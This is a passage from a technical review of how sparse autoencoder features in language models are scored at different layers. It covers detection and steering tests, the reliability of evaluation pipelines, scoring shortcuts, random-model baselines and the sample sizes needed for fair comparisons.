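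| | Early layer | Late layer |
|---|---|---|
| Features with a simple trigger and a diffuse effect | 80 | 20 |
| Features with a complicated trigger and a simple effect | 20 | 80 |
| Average detection score | 84% | 66% |
| Average output test score | 46% | 64% |

The early layer scores 18 points higher than the late layer on detection and 18 points lower on the output test, so a researcher who ran only one test would rank one layer above the other. But neither layer has worse features, since each feature in both layers has exactly one good description.

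Combining the scores into one number doesn't solve the problem, because the comparison then depends on how the tests are scaled. Here both layers average 65%, but guessing scores 50% on detection and 33% on the output test. If we rescale both tests so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect result scores 100, the early layer averages 43.5 and the other layer 39.

An average can also hide features that have no good description. In a third layer, half the features might be simple on both the input and output sides, and the other half on neither. Its averages would be 75% and 55%, which again average 65%. Researchers need both scores for each feature to tell this layer from the other two.

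### Which features count

A layer's average normally gives every sampled feature the same weight, although some features are far more active than others. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, define a feature's dominance on an input as its share of the total activation:

$$\rho_i(x) = \frac{|f_i(x)|}{\sum_j |f_j(x)|}$$

One evaluation covered hundreds of autoencoders with thousands of features each. In the median autoencoder, the ten most frequently active features account for 7.8% of the activation on an input, and in some they account for over 30%. The most dominant features also tend to be less interpretable than the rest.

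An equal-weight average therefore estimates how well a pipeline describes a randomly chosen feature, while weighting each score by the feature's average dominance would estimate how well it describes the layer's activity. Zhang and Wang studied autoencoder designs, not depth, but the two averages could rank layers differently if dominance is more concentrated at some layers than at others.

### How much pipeline settings move the scores

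Scores for different layers often come from different papers, whose pipelines also differ. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (July 2026), van der Ben, Roch and colleagues measured how much such differences affect the scores. They scored about 250 features at a time from Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, changing one part of the pipeline in each experiment: the body of text, the random draw of activating examples, the explainer (Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini) or the wording of the description. They also compared three autoencoder designs.

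To measure reliability, they used the intraclass correlation coefficient:

$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

The first variance is between features, and the second is between repeated scores of the same feature. A value near 1 means that features keep their scores when the setting changes. Near 0, the differences between features in any one run are mostly noise. Each cell gives the value for Pythia and then for Apertus:

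| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draw of examples | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 |
| Body of text | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 |
| Explainer | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 |
| Wording | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 |

For simulation on Pythia, the draw alone accounted for 59% of the variance in scores, while the autoencoder design accounted for less than 7%. The design's largest share was 11%, for detection on Apertus, where the body of text accounted for 50%. These shares are approximate because the researchers didn't test every combination of settings.

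Some of the variation between bodies of text may be legitimate, since a feature for programming terms could behave differently on Wikipedia than on code. But the ten features with the highest simulation scores overlapped less than expected by chance between The Pile and C4, even though both are general collections of text.

The experiments used only layer 8 of Pythia and layer 16 of Apertus, so they don't show how settings affect a comparison of layers. Averages varied much less than the scores of single features. Across the four bodies of text, Pythia's mean detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688, while its mean simulation score ranged from 0.567 to 0.705. If two papers report simulation scores for different layers that differ by 0.1, the choice of text alone could explain the gap. The risk is smaller within one paper that uses the same text throughout, unless that text suits some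 layers better than others.

### Scoring well without reading the description

A high score may not be evidence that the description is good. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) tested this with simple rules that ignore the description. In Neuronpedia's stored fuzzing runs for GPT-2 small, activating excerpts have an average of 1.9 marked tokens, and non-activating ones have 3.6. A rule that only counts the marks, given the number in non-activating excerpts, had a balanced accuracy of 96.9% over 500 features, compared with 83.8% for the language models that read the descriptions. A rule that used only the unlabeled marks scored 90.2% on 500 new features, compared with 84.4% for the language models.

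At least one scorer doesn't seem to use this shortcut. When Chen rebuilt the excerpts so that the marks no longer revealed the answer, the counting rule's accuracy fell to about 50%, while that of Llama 3.1 70B changed by only 0.1 percentage points. Chen concludes that we can learn little about the description from the level of these scores, but doesn't claim that published rankings of features or dictionaries are wrong.

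Chen ran fuzzing on layer 8 of GPT-2 small and on 12 features from layer 20 of Gemma-2 2B, but didn't compare layers. The number of marks depends on how many tokens a feature is active on. If late features are active over longer stretches of text, the scores from a scorer that did use the shortcut could vary with depth for reasons unrelated to the descriptions.

Excerpt length affects scores too. Chen also ran simulation with Jev, a commercial model that chooses between fixed answers, and it scored 0.084 higher on 17-token excerpts than on 64-token ones. A fair comparison would therefore use the same excerpt length at every layer.

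### Dictionaries trained on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested multiple layers in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained autoencoders on the residual stream of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, using both the trained models and versions with random weights, and computed fuzzing scores for 100 features from each autoencoder. In the largest model, which they sampled at every fourth layer, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. Scores fell close to chance only when the researchers replaced every token's vector with new noise every time the token appeared. In the smallest models, the random versions scored lower than the trained version.

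A random network hasn't learned anything, but it still passes along information about which token it received. A feature that is active on a single token is easy to describe, whether or not the model has learned to use it. To check for such features, Heap and colleagues measured how widely a feature's activation is spread over different tokens. If $p_t$ is the share of its activation on token $t$, the entropy is

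$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

A feature active on only one token has an entropy of 0, and one equally active on eight tokens has an entropy of 3. Entropy rose with depth in the trained models, but in the random models it was usually lower and didn't rise.

Fuzzing scores can therefore be similar at two layers even when features at one mostly detect single tokens and features at the other respond to more varied text. This calls for caution about the flat scores that Paulo and colleagues found in most of Gemma 2 9B. Heap and colleagues argue only that high average scores aren't enough to show that the features are meaningful, not that autoencoders fail on trained models.

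Random weights would be a poor baseline for output scores because a random model doesn't produce meaningful text. Steering a trained model with random directions, as Paulo and colleagues did, is a better control.

### Feature sensitivity

A description can score well and still cover many texts that don't activate the feature. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* examines 2,061 features from a dictionary of about a million at layer 12 of Gemma-2 2B. For each feature, GPT-4.1 mini read 15 activating excerpts and wrote ten similar texts. Of the 1,347 features with an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 were active on half of the new texts or fewer, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. People judged 79% of the new texts that failed to activate a feature to be indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of further real examples, so poor imitation doesn't explain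 the failures.

The study takes all its Gemma dictionaries from layer 12, so it can't show whether sensitivity changes with depth. It found that sensitivity falls as dictionaries get wider, so comparing a dictionary of 16,000 features at one layer with one of 131,000 at another would mix the effects of width and depth.

The researchers also excluded features that had fewer than 15 activating examples in two million tokens, or for which less than 90% of the examples still activated the feature after being cut to the ten tokens on either side. This removed 51% of the features sampled from dictionaries of 65,000 and 79% from dictionaries of a million. If late features depend on longer context, the same rules would remove more of them, and the remaining features would be simpler than is typical for the layer.

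### What changes between layers in an output test

An output score also depends on how the researchers steer. The same coefficient doesn't steer equally strongly at every layer, which may be why Khan and colleagues found more features that missed their threshold in the deeper layers of the Gemma models. Those features could still change the model's behavior. The Arad output score adjusts for the size of activations, but not for how strongly later layers respond.

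Gur-Arieh and colleagues instead match the KL divergence, but only for the first of up to 25 tokens. Over a whole text, the expected divergences at each token add up:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_{n=1}^{25} \mathbb{E}_{y_{<n}\sim P}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(\cdot \mid y_{<n})\,\|\,Q(\cdot \mid y_{<n})\big)\Big]$$

Here $y_{<n}$ is the text before token $n$. Suppose two features both have a divergence of 0.5 at the first token. If one stays at 0.5 and the other drops to 0.1 from the second token on, their totals are 12.5 and 2.9, so the judge has much less evidence for the second feature. Yan and colleagues found that effects spread over later positions differently in early and late layers, so matching the divergence at one token may favor some layers.

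The measured effect of steering also depends on the contexts used and the run it is compared with. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* describes a protocol that sets the steering strength on a fixed set of contexts, separate from the test examples. It measures divergence from an unsteered run that also uses the sparse reconstruction, and reports the effect of the reconstruction separately. This matters when comparing layers because reconstruction quality varies between them. In *SAE Interprets MoE* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the unexplained variance is 12.6% at layer 4 of Qwen3-30B-A3B, 25.1% at layer 30 and 7.6% at layer 46. If steering replaces the model's vector with the reconstruction, part of the measured change may come from reconstruction error rather than the feature.

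Interventions at different layers can change the output by exactly the same amount yet differ greatly inside the model. When researchers change an early feature, many later layers can amplify the change or undo it. If those layers mostly undo it, researchers have to push the feature much harder to reach the same output divergence, which may take the model outside its normal range and produce garbled text. Reporting the size of the push relative to the residual-stream vector would reveal these larger interventions.

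Steering can also fail at a moderate divergence. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) reports 30 attempts to steer a model toward a target answer. None succeeded at a divergence of 12 or more, and only seven of the 19 below 12 did. The rise in divergence per unit of steering varied fivefold between cases. The comparison is between cases, not layers, but it shows that effects of the same size may not be equally clear in content.

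The control features can affect the result as well. Suppose the judge always recognizes text with a clear theme, correctly accepts or rejects it, and guesses among whatever is left. A feature whose steered text has no clear theme can then pass if both controls are easy to rule out. If the controls come from the feature's own layer, its chance of passing depends on its neighbors:

| Features in the layer with clear effects | Chance that a feature without one passes |
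|---|---|
| 20% | 41% |
| 80% | 81% |

The same feature would therefore pass about twice as often in the second layer. Shuffling the descriptions wouldn't reveal the problem, because a random description should pass a third of the time in either layer. Using the same control texts for every layer would avoid the problem.

### Telling the explainer which layer a feature is in

Since features seem to change with depth, it might help to tell the explainer which layer a feature is in. In November 2026, Zhuo and colleagues did this for layers 4, 30 and 46 of Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 48 layers. Their explainer, GPT-5.5, receives ten activating texts, the ten tokens that the feature's projection raises most, the ten it lowers most, and the layer's number and relative depth. They prompt it to expect surface patterns in shallow layers, abstract features in middle layers and output features in deep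 layers.

The prompt calls this expectation "a tiebreaker, not a constraint", and the explainer should override it when the texts or tokens give stronger evidence. Descriptions of output features begin with "Say" or "Don't Say", as in "Say closing parenthesis". If the evidence has no consistent pattern, the explainer can answer "Uninterpretable".

These instructions are sensible for labeling features, but they make the labels less suitable for comparing layers. If more descriptions began with "Say" at layer 46 than at layer 4, the prompt could have caused some of the difference. Zhuo and colleagues used the descriptions to work out what different parts of the model specialize in, which doesn't test whether the layer information improves accuracy. Running the same explainer three times, telling it the correct layer, a wrong layer and no layer, would test this.

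Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of test on a different explainer in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to describe its own features from each feature's vector and layer number. On 100 prompts, they compared the first ten tokens of each description with those the explainer wrote when the layer number was missing or wrong. Removing the layer number left 77.3% of the tokens unchanged, and giving a wrong one left 75.2% unchanged.

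Li and colleagues suggest that features from different layers may lie in roughly similar spaces, so the explainer doesn't need to know which layer a feature comes from. Their evidence is that copying the description of the most similar known feature worked better when they searched all layers rather than only the feature's own. In Gemma-2 9B, however, the two searches did about equally well, at 32.4% and 33.1%.

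The explainer may also be able to infer the layer from the vector. For another task, Li and colleagues trained the model to identify which token and group of layers a vector came from, given the vector and its text, and it was right 98.7% of the time. Those vectors were ordinary activations, not autoencoder features, but a layer number could be redundant for features too.

The two approaches don't necessarily conflict. GPT-5.5 never receives the vector, so the layer number may give it information it can't get elsewhere. Li and colleagues' explainer also learned to describe only which inputs activate a feature. Depth could matter more when deciding whether to describe a feature by its inputs or its outputs.

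### What a fair comparison would report

A fair comparison would use the same explainer, texts and number of revision rounds at every layer, since the DAFI agent's revisions removed most of the gap between layers. It would then report:

| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
| Scores | input and output scores for the same features, paired feature by feature |
| Steering strength | KL divergence over the whole generated text, and the size of the push inside the model |
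| Baselines | chance, shuffled descriptions, the best rule that ignores the description, a dictionary from a random model for input scores, and random directions for output scores |
| Spread | the range across features, and how much it changes when the draw is repeated |
| Site | residual stream or MLP, dictionary width and sparsity, and the share of features excluded |

Gur-Arieh and colleagues found lower output scores for MLP features, so a difference in scores between an MLP dictionary at one layer and a residual-stream dictionary at another could come from the site rather than the depth.

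Arad and colleagues show the spread of scores by plotting the median and the middle half of the features at each layer. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025), which studies an image model, defines both a layer's average steerability and the share of its features above a threshold. The share can distinguish layers with equal averages. If every feature in one layer scores 0.3, while in another 30% score 1 and the rest score 0, both layers average 0.3. But with a threshold of 0.5, 30% of the features in the second layer count as steerable, compared with none in the first.

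Van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating the scoring with new random draws to check that the spread isn't just noise. They treat an intraclass correlation below 0.5 as a sign that the scores are unreliable. They also recommend checking whether the same features rank highest each time, with an overlap at least twice what chance would produce.

A fair comparison also needs enough features. For a pass-or-fail test with pass rates near 50%, the 95% margin of error on the difference between two layers is about $1.39/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of features per layer. With 40 features per layer, the number Gur-Arieh and colleagues took from each autoencoder, the margin is 22 percentage points. A margin of ten points requires about 190 features per layer, and a margin of five points requires about 770.
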